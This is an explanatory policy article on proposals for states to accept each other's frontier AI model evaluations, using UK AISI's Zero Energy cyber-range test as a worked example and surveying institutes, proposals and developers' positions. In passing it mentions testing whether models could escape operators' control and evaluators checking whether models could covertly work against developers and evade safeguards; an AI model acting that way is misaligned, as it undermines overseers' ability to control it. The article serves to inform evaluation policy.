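# Proposals for reciprocal acceptance of frontier AI model evaluations among states

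## What it means for one state to accept another's evaluation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies offer such models to users in many countries at once, and governments want to know whether a new one could help somebody break into a power company's network or could escape its operators' control. They try to find out through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Several governments and private organisations now run evaluations, each with its own methods.

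Under reciprocal acceptance, each participating state would treat an evaluation done under another state's authority as if its own authorities had carried it out, so one test could count in many countries. The older term for this in trade law is mutual recognition. No agreement known to be in force in December 2026 obliges any state to do this for frontier models. Proposals differ in what a state would be accepting, because an evaluation has several steps and a state could accept some of them and redo the rest.

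### One cyber test from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the British science and technology department, published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test runs on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. This range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing commercially sensitive research. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it.

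The UK AI Security Institute first needed access to the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It had argued for that kind of access in 2024, saying that tests must bring out a model's full capabilities to gauge the risk. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists a "helpful only" version of the model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and regular technical talks with the developer's own testers. Developers can refuse, because the institute has no legal power to compel them and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. By December the institute was still publishing results on OpenAI's models, though it had yet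 to report any for other developers on Zero Energy.

Evaluators also have to choose which danger to look for. UK AISI works from risk models, which trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm in the world. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders, and the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the result could not show whether the model would get into a well-defended system. To find out, the institute spent five months building the Zero Energy range and consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence authority, on the design.

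The evaluation protocol is the written procedure for the test, covering the tasks, the tools the model gets, the number of attempts, the scoring and the reporting. In Zero Energy, the model started on a virtual machine with access to the simulated network but no login credentials for it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that to succeed, the model had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the administrator account in the research part of the network. The model was given only this objective. Small choices in a protocol can change the result considerably. On The Last Ones, each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An institute that could afford less computing would probably have reported weaker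 performance.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished; an infrastructure problem cut short one more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first compromising the machines on the network's outer edge. The institute therefore measured something closer to an attack by someone already inside the network than to a break-in, which nobody could tell from the scores alone.

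A state needs the full report to see the limits of a test. UK AISI published a technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), alongside its blog post, and Help Net Security described its caveats. No security team was watching the simulated network, and one built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation. The patches dated from before September 2026, and there were no cloud services or real users. These gaps made the network easier to attack than many real targets. The institute also thinks its test understates the models' capabilities, and that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the attack could all have improved the results.

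Judging how much danger the scores imply for the country is a separate step, and here a different body, NCSC, took it. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. The government action that followed was advice to the possible victims of an attack, and it put no condition on OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that NCSC told organisations to take legacy systems offline and to regard any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Another government with the same report might have demanded stronger safeguards before the model went on sale, or done nothing.

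### Where acceptance could attach

If Japan wanted to use this evaluation, it could accept only the protocol and run the same test itself. It could accept the scores without repeating the runs, or accept the whole report, including the British account of what went wrong and what the range left out. It could also adopt NCSC's judgement of the risk, or even bind itself to follow the British decision. Each step saves more work but requires more trust. The later steps also depend more on local facts. Zero Energy has no cloud services, for example, so what the result means for a country depends partly on how its companies run their networks. Most proposals for reciprocal acceptance stop before the decision. States would accept each other's evidence but keep their regulatory discretion, the freedom to decide what evidence they need and what follows from it. There is also no certificate for another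 state to accept, as there might be for a tested electrical appliance. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and the Zero Energy report makes no such claim.

### Acceptance, harmonization, sharing and reliance

Writers on AI policy often conflate reciprocal acceptance with looser forms of cooperation. Reciprocal acceptance binds both states. Japan would have to treat British scores as if its own institute had produced them, and the UK would have to do the same with Japanese scores. Harmonization means making the tests or rules the same. Both countries would adopt the Zero Energy protocol, but each could still insist on its own runs. When states only share information, the recipient doesn't have to give the findings any particular weight. UK AISI might send its run logs to the Korean institute, which could file them and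 test the model anyway. One-way reliance involves no bargain. A country without an institute might read the British report and warn its banks, with no promise from the UK in return.

The difference between harmonization and acceptance matters most for cost. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations with little variation between regions could help companies reduce costs and operate across borders. That may be right, since a developer would prepare for one kind of test instead of several, but ten regulators could still each ask for their own run of the same test. Conversely, two states with quite different tests could accept each other's results if each trusted the other's competence, although harmonization would make that trust easier to establish.

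### Who tests frontier models

UK AISI was set up in November 2023 and publishes much of its work. It is not a regulator, and it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the department re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since been renamed again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing. It also relies on developers' consent. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind,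 Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It has voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic as well. It also leads a taskforce on the national-security risks of AI models, which had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The European Union's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act and can request information from developers and impose sanctions. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay from 2024 on the same OECD site, contrasts the Office's legal guarantees of access to models with the weaker position of institutes elsewhere, and lists such differences in mandate among the obstacles to sharing data. These differences would also complicate acceptance. A score used in voluntary talks with a developer in London or Washington could become evidence in an enforcement case in Brussels, where a company would have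 good reason to contest how a foreign institute arrived at it.

Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore take part in the international work through their own government bodies. Countries outside this group are building capacity too. India has an institute, and the AI safety centre at Poland's NASK National Research Institute agreed in October 2026 to work with OpenAI on ways to evaluate increasingly capable systems, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research*.

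Third-party evaluators are neither developers nor regulators. In November 2026 OpenAI named four that would work inside its laboratories: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look at alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see source code, training data and intermediate versions of a model, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is more than UK AISI asked for in 2024. But the assessments rest on agreements with the company being assessed, without any state's authority. Before one state could accept them from another, some government would have to vouch for the evaluator,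 a step that proposals for accreditation address.

### The Network, and what exists in late 2026

Most of the government bodies meet in one forum, an international network of AI safety institutes. Leaders announced it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it began that November. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American centre with founding it. The network's ten members are the EU and the nine countries already named, which include the UK, the US and Kenya. Germany and Italy, which belonged to the group announced in Seoul, have no seats of their own.

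At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. Nominally, the change narrowed the Network's work to methods. That could help reciprocal acceptance, which needs methods that others can check, but the members did not commit to using one another's results.

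By February 2026 the members had agreed on the fairly basic points that an evaluation needs a clear objective, that others should in principle be able to repeat it, and that reports should state their uncertainties. They had not settled how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities or how flexible a common report template should be, both of which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as open. Either question could delay acceptance, since a state can hardly accept a report whose crucial parts it is not allowed to read.

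The first shared guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), followed in July 2026 and covers automated tests of language models, in which software grades the answers. Under this guidance, evaluators should keep scoring criteria constant across models but may adapt the prompts to each model when they want to see its best performance. It does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, although the Network thinks that many of the same practices apply to agent tests. Zero Energy, the evaluation that drew the most attention in December, is an agent test, so it falls outside the only document that all ten members share. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as the next topic.

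Some pairs of countries also have agreements alongside the Network. In 2024 the British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in which they planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and agreed to explore staff exchanges, according to IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. The UK and Canada have a similar partnership that includes sharing computing resources. In joint testing exercises, several institutes run an agreed test on the same models and compare findings, as Korea and Singapore recently did for data leakage by AI agents. The published accounts of these arrangements describe no obligation for a state to accept a partner's result or to refrain from repeating the test.

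In the newest initiative, on 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, backed a call from Paris for independent assessments of AI models and a public directory of non-sensitive results. A directory would make findings easier to share and easier for smaller states to rely on. But the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

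## The case for government institutes accepting each other's evaluations

### Few testers, and models that go everywhere

Governments employ few people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. In the autumn of 2024, shortly before the institutes' first joint meeting, the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each and most members' budgets were around $10 million a year, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The UK was an exception, with about £50 million. Testing experience also varied. By March 2025 the UK institute had evaluated 16 models, while the EU's AI Office had not yet carried out a technical evaluation and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser, according to *Looking Ahead* (2025) by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues.

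Supporters of reciprocal acceptance start from this shortage of experts. If Japan and Canada each spent five months building their own version of Britain's Zero Energy range, to test the same model for much the same thing, the three governments would learn more than one of them alone, but probably not three times as much. During that time, those engineers would not be working on the risks of biological weapons or loss of control. In *Safer together*, an essay written for the OECD's AI policy site shortly before that first meeting, the policy organisation The Future Society suggests that institutes could specialise, some in incident response and others in technical evaluations. Each could then use the others' work, and they would compete less for the same few experts.

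This division of labour is plausible because the models are largely the same everywhere, so a British finding that a model can break into a company's network is also relevant to Japan. Keeping an untested model off the domestic market protects a country only partly, because an attacker can use it from abroad. Governments accept that the risks cross borders even when they disagree about regulation. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories describe frontier models as crossing borders in their development, deployment and impact, and call the risks inherently global.

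### A minimum for states that cannot test

Most countries have no institute, and accepting other countries' evaluations appeals to them more for protection than for savings. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that no country is immune to autonomous cyberattacks or to chemical and biological threats. Yet they think it might waste resources if every country founded an institute to join the Network. They mention regional institutes as one answer, each representing many countries, much as the AI Office does for the EU.

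Such states would benefit from a common minimum standard of testing. A competent institute somewhere would test every frontier model to at least that standard, and all participating states could rely on the result. Thurnherr and colleagues add that fragmented national approaches raise the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which a company places its work wherever the rules are lightest. If every participating country applied the same minimum, a company would gain less by moving between them.

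Governments could accept each other's evaluations without agreeing on how much danger is tolerable. CSIS compares common definitions to a measuring stick on which each government picks its own mark, as countries do with the safety of cars and aircraft. A cautious state could demand a better score than its neighbour on the same test. The shared minimum standard could still be weak, and it wouldn't cover models whose developers refused access, because the British and American institutes both test only with the developer's consent.

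### What acceptance would add to sharing

A sceptic who agrees with all this could still ask why states should promise to accept each other's evaluations when they could simply share their reports.

The sceptic is largely right about countries without an institute. Such a country has no tests of its own to give up, so a promise to accept British results would change little. It would gain more from a British promise to keep supplying those results, including the parts that the UK doesn't publish.

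For countries that do test, the saving depends on what they would otherwise repeat. At the reported costs for Zero Energy, all the runs on both OpenAI models cost about $7,000 in total, assuming each run cost the same as the median run. That is very little compared with five months of engineering, so Japan would save far more by borrowing the range than by accepting the scores. But the UK might be reluctant to lend it, because a test loses much of its value if its tasks leak into the training data of later models. The Japanese institute would also need OpenAI's permission to run the models without their safeguards, and a developer might give one government that permission but refuse it to others if ten asked. Adan and colleagues argue that sharing results would keep institutes well informed even when only some of them have access to models for testing.

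Access is probably a better argument for using foreign results than the price of computing, at least for this kind of test. An institute can use foreign results without promising to, but the promise matters when governments plan around it. If Canada decides not to hire biologists because the UK has some, it needs to know that British results will keep coming and that Canadian ministers will treat them as sufficient. Acceptance also matters where a result has legal consequences. Unless the EU's AI Office treats a British score as equivalent to its own, a developer may have to go through a similar test again, so developers also have reason to want formal acceptance.

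Most existing proposals would have institutes share results or agree on methods, while leaving each state free to repeat any test. Only a few would have a state treat another state's evaluations as its own.

### Proposals to recognise results

The Future Society's *Safer together* makes the plainest call for reciprocal acceptance. It proposes mutual recognition, in which each member of the Network would accept every other member's evaluations, so that a model tested by one institute "can gain credibility across the entire network". The expected benefits are less duplication for institutes and lower costs for developers.

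The proposal is only two sentences long and leaves much open. A regulator could find a foreign result credible and still order a second test, because credibility does not create a duty to accept the result. The essay also makes membership of the Network the only condition for recognition. In 2024 membership would have been weak evidence of competence, since, as CSIS noted, Kenya and Australia had not yet said clearly whether they would set up institutes. The Future Society wants clear membership criteria and a secretariat to manage admissions and work on standardising evaluations. Admission would be the main check on quality under such a scheme, because all other members would recognise a new member's results from the day it joined.

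Whoever ran the secretariat would have influence. If the job rotated among members, priorities could shift and the secretariat could lose its institutional memory, according to the essay. A permanent home in one country would be more stable but might look biased towards the host. An intergovernmental organisation such as the OECD or the UN would include more countries, but decisions would be slower and dealings with AI companies more difficult.

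The Future Society also warns that its own idea, specialisation, could seriously harm institutes if they rely too much on each other in critical areas, because a political shift or a diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation. This risk applies at least as strongly to recognition. An institute that had accepted a partner's biological tests for five years might no longer have anybody who could run them. Each institute should probably keep enough staff to check a partner's work and to resume testing if it had to, though this would reduce the saving.

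Thurnherr and colleagues, in a brief published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose recognition between only two bodies, the UK institute and the EU AI Office. They sort the possible joint work into four levels:

- Collaboration means that staff from both bodies work on a common problem together.
- Coordination means that each body adapts its activities to the other's, to avoid duplication and make results compatible.
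- Communication means passing on information without expecting the other side to change what it does.
- Separation means working independently, because of sensitivity, different priorities or a lack of resources.

The brief lists "Mutually recognise evaluation results" under collaboration in its table of ideas but never explains how this would work. Its general conditions give some idea of the limits. The brief recommends collaboration where the matter is hardly sensitive and raises no information security concerns. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks mostly fail that condition. The brief puts evaluations that need sensitive information or privileged access to a model under separation, and gives pre-deployment tests for national-security threats as an example. If these conditions apply to recognition as written, the two bodies would recognise each other's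 less sensitive results and keep many of the most important ones to themselves.

The brief gives more detail on how to divide the work. The two bodies would agree on who evaluates which systems and meet periodically to interpret the results, perhaps starting with a memorandum of understanding. The UK institute might lead on new methods and frontier capabilities, while the AI Office worked on standardising evaluations and building them into regulation. Thurnherr and colleagues think that the UK's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations could help the AI Office and help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. British results would then have a legal use in the EU that they don't have in the UK. The UK institute had little to accept in return in March 2025, because the AI Office hadn't yet run any evaluations.

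The two bodies would deliberately duplicate some work. Where methods are uncertain, both should interpret the same results separately and compare their conclusions. Each should also set its own risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which it would act, to suit domestic priorities. This is close to the arrangement in which states accept each other's evidence but make their own decisions, and it seems the more realistic version of reciprocal acceptance for two bodies with such different legal powers.

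### Proposals that stop at common methods

Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose dividing the Network into tiers. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and full access to shared resources, and would need strong cybersecurity in return. Countries at an early stage of AI safety work would be associates, which could join working groups and use selected resources but not vote. Other governments, companies and international bodies could join particular projects as observers.

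Under this plan, institutes would share some results, but nobody would have to accept them. Adan and colleagues see two drawbacks even to sharing. Companies might be less willing to volunteer for testing if they knew the findings would be shared, and governments might not want to reveal results that bear on national security. Adan and colleagues suggest sharing methods for national-security tests only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. For other information, they would like formal, secure channels modeled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, which helps national financial-intelligence units exchange information.

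They also advise against giving the whole Network access to models before release, at least for now. Wider access would let more institutes test the models and spare companies from dealing with each institute separately. But the information is highly sensitive, and companies probably volunteer it to the US and UK partly because those governments can put pressure on them, which the Network can't do. If that reasoning still holds, most members will have to use results from the few institutes with access or have none, whether or not they sign an agreement on acceptance.

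A rule could require core members to accept each other's results and leave associates free to use them, but Adan and colleagues don't propose one. They are also a little inconsistent about how far agreement should go. At one point they leave the acceptable level of risk outside the Network's scope because they consider it a question of values. Elsewhere they hope that cooperation on evaluations will produce shared expectations about appropriate safety thresholds.

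CSIS also recommends common methods. In the medium term, members would develop a shared, evidence-based approach to testing and at least agree on what a method such as red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) consists of, though they might not all require the same assessments. New members might have to show a minimum of expertise before joining, and members that contributed more would have more say. This would give states much of what they need to trust one another's results, without committing them to do so. CSIS also imagines institutes working like the US road-safety agency, whose five-star crash ratings carmakers use in their advertising. A developer could tell customers that its model had passed, although the UK institute has not been willing to claim that much for its tests.

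CSIS argues partly on trade grounds that companies often face prohibitive costs when they have to prove a product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions. Microsoft funded the paper and has an interest in this argument because it sells AI services around the world. CSIS also appeals more directly to American interests. It expects the Network to shape safety practices that will mostly affect US companies, and it wants the US in discussions with the AI Office while the EU decides what to require of those companies.

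Institutes could also write formal standards together. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that might do this. It rates each on responsiveness (how well the group could keep up with changes in AI), legitimacy (how widely others would trust its standards) and technical expertise.

| Who would write the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
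|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, UK, EU, Japan and South Korea | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The AI committee of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, with 39 participating members in August 2024 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside |

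The paper bases its ratings on judgement rather than measurement, but they reflect a familiar trade-off between speed and broad acceptance. Allied institutes could move quickly, but China might reject what they produced. The ISO and IEC committee has members from most regions, but it usually revises a standard only every five years, which is a long time for a test of frontier models. The paper therefore proposes that the groups work in parallel, with the institutes providing continuity between them. Most institutes would first need a wider mandate.

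All of this is harmonization, but it goes further than recognition would in one respect. The paper describes safety thresholds as suitable for the Seoul group, and these define how much danger is too much. Thurnherr and colleagues would leave that judgement to each side.

Under a memorandum described by the Australian Department of Industry, Australia and Canada exchange information on methods, tools and evaluations and do joint research on reducing the risks of advanced AI. They also support internationally recognised guidelines on evaluation. The listed areas of cooperation don't include accepting each other's evaluation results either.

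### Certifying states instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, predates all of these institutes and is considerably more ambitious. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. The organization would examine whether the United States properly supervises companies like OpenAI, but would not inspect OpenAI or test GPT-6 Astra itself.

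States would first agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. Each would then put the standards into its own law and enforce them through its own regulator, for instance by licensing developers and holding them liable for harm. An international organisation would check each jurisdiction and certify those that met the standards. Companies would continue to deal with their national regulator.

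A certificate alone gives a government little reason to submit to inspection, so Trager and colleagues add trade measures. Participating states would ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions if the goods had AI anywhere in their supply chain. They could also stop selling those jurisdictions what AI developers need, such as specialised chips. If a country didn't regulate a developer it hosted, its exporters would lose customers in every participating state, and the developer would have trouble buying hardware. The government could restore this trade by passing a suitable law and inviting inspectors in. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could require a state to apply these trade rules, in which case each new member would make it more expensive for others to stay out.

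The scheme borrows from organisations that already assess governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states oversee aviation and leaves them to supervise airlines. The Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks elsewhere more careful about doing business there.

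Jurisdictional certification would require more trust than recognizing test results. Without needing to see any test scores, an importing state would rely on another government's entire system of oversight, including its decisions about which developers to license, because an international inspector had approved that system. But the import ban only excludes models from uncertified jurisdictions. Full reciprocal acceptance would also require states to promise to admit every model from a certified jurisdiction and to give up their own tests.

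The trade measures also look difficult to apply. A customs officer can't tell from a gearbox whether an engineer in an uncertified country used a model to design it, and many AI products are online services that never pass through customs. The threat would be weakest against the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, because everybody else wants its market and chips. The whole plan also depends on an agreement about minimum standards, and the Network's consensus is still too basic to give inspectors much to certify against.

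### The Paris Call and the G7

The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text of the Paris Call, which came out of a remote meeting convened by President Macron on 9 November. The signatories commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The framework is meant to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. The signatories see a role for the Network in making methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".

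The signatories would publish their non-sensitive findings in a standardised format in a public repository, which could also hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and risk assessments. A common format would remove one obstacle to acceptance. How much the repository helps depends on what governments consider sensitive, though Zero Energy suggests that they can publish a fair amount, even about dangerous abilities.

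The Paris Call does not commit anyone to accept another state's evaluation as equivalent or to refrain from repeating a test. Its closest provision is a commitment to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Norway could use that wording to recognise a British standard, but it would not have to, and recognising a standard is different from accepting a test done under it. Developers agree to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

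Official lists differ on who signed the Call. The Dutch government names nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), listed only six of these, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The Call remained open to new signatories, so the three may have joined slightly later. Seven companies took part in the meeting, but both lists name nine as signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list adds Sakana AI and four civil-society organisations. Neither list includes Google, Meta or xAI.

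The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the talks. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* that the EU had no official representative among the participants. Even the longer Dutch list of signatories includes only four of the Network's ten members: Canada, France, Japan and the UK. An evaluation framework without the American institute and the EU's AI Office would lack the home government of most frontier developers and the regulator with the strongest legal powers over them.

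The G7 had done some of the groundwork. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) says the Paris meeting continued contacts between political leaders and AI executives at the Évian summit on 17 June, and the signatories of the Call list the Évian meeting among the efforts they are building on. The G7's digital ministers also met in Paris during the French presidency. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* lists their priorities as secure AI, openness in AI, the resilience of the digital sector and the online safety of minors, and mentions no agreement on accepting evaluations.

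The G20 may take up the subject when the UK chairs it in 2027. Libnanews reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the UK institute's expertise at the Paris meeting and wants AI to be prominent during the UK's chairmanship, to advance international standards. The G20 includes China, as well as the United States, the EU, Australia and South Korea, which are Network members but are missing from the Paris lists.

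## The developers' case: repeated testing costs too much

In March 2024, two months before governments announced the Network, the developer Anthropic suggested that countries experiment with mutual recognition. Developers have an interest in the idea because every new testing regime takes up their staff's time and may delay a release. But their policy papers ask for common rules much more often than for acceptance of test results, and developers can still refuse most of the government tests they might want to avoid repeating.

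### What the companies ask for

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) describes a regime in which outside organisations would test only the largest models. Companies would start with a fast automated test that covered many risks and favoured false alarms over missed problems. If the test found a possible problem, human experts would probably examine the model more thoroughly. Anthropic expected that the law would eventually require some form of outside testing before wide deployment. It also wanted the regime to help countries coordinate, through shared standards and "experimenting with Mutual Recognition agreements". It didn't explain which results countries would recognise, or what a government could do if it doubted a result.

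The article was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, but the company's newer proposal omits the idea. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends that governments require large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish its own view of the risks. Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US government and encourages other governments to tailor it to their own authority and capacity, which could well produce different rules in different countries.

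Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures against biological, cyber and autonomy risks would be more effective and "less burdensome to industry" if democracies coordinated them, because companies could then comply with compatible standards. He is arguing for harmonization, and he wants each nation to keep full authority over its own affairs.

OpenAI made its most concrete request for acceptance to California. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking the state not to duplicate the requirements of similar democratic regimes (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He proposed that California treat a developer as compliant once it had signed either the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the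 AI Act, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California would then have accepted a developer's promise to follow another authority's rules, without necessarily seeing a test result.

By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing compulsory tests. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) outlines a federal law under which the American centre, then still called CAISI, would evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend changes but couldn't block a model, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would override US state laws on the same risks. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year, under common standards that allow "interoperable audits across jurisdictions". This comes fairly close to reciprocal acceptance, but the audits would check whether a company follows its safety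 rules and its own procedures, and OpenAI doesn't propose requiring any government to accept another's auditor.

In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for countries to coordinate evaluation, reporting and governance. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the company sees three problems: national rules on evaluation and reporting are fragmented, countries acting alone struggle to coordinate, and expertise in advanced models is unequal. AI institutes would help develop shared technical standards, and each government would decide whether and how to put them into law. OpenAI does not intend the framework as a licensing system or a compulsory check before release.

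Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory domestic rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The two requests are compatible because the US could make its own tests compulsory and still use shared methods.

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on best practices and standards. The Forum has concentrated on how to test. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommends that NIST add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI to its planned testing standard, since some practices for these models matter less for narrower systems. Other countries might adopt this guidance, making their tests more alike, but the recommendation concerns suitable methods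 rather than cost. Microsoft has supported the cost argument more directly by funding the CSIS paper that warned of ten metrics in ten jurisdictions.

### Differing laws and repeated tests

Most of these complaints concern laws. OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" that could result from the roughly 1,000 bills then moving through US state legislatures. Laws can differ on what counts as a safety incident, how soon a company must report one, or who can sue. A company with users in all 50 states needs lawyers to keep track of these differences even if no state ever tests a model.

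Lehane (2026) repeats the complaint in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and adds that a patchwork is hard to enforce, confuses consumers and diverts resources that developers could better use for safety. Reciprocal acceptance would solve little of this. If California accepted a federal cyber evaluation, OpenAI would still have to meet California's own deadline for reporting incidents.

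A complaint about repeated tests would be that when two governments measure the same ability in the same model, the second learns very little. Lehane comes closest to making this complaint when he describes the federal cyber tests of mid-2026. The government was testing models before it had finished its framework, and he reports that companies learned from this that they need a consistent and repeatable process. But he is describing unsettled procedures, mostly within one government, and gives no example of a repeated test.

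OpenAI also has an objection that has little to do with cost. It argues that differing evaluations, reporting requirements and definitions of incidents make it harder for countries to compare risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Common methods would help, but reciprocal acceptance without them could make comparison even harder, because governments would be treating the results of quite different tests as equivalent.

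### Who asks for tests in late 2026

The amount of duplication depends first on how many governments ask for tests and whether a developer can refuse. These are the main demands on American and European developers:

| Who asks | What they ask for | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Evaluations by the developer, with the power to run its own | No |
| US government | Early access for cyber tests, and other tests by agreement with the American centre | Yes |
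| UK AISI | Access to models for its own tests | Yes |
| California and New York | Published safety frameworks and incident reports (in New York from January 2027) | No |
| Illinois, under SB 315 | Independent verification of key disclosures | No |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the Commission can fine those that don't. The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, mainly when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance or when the Commission is investigating a serious risk. A developer with good documents, perhaps including a British report, might therefore never face a second test by the Commission.

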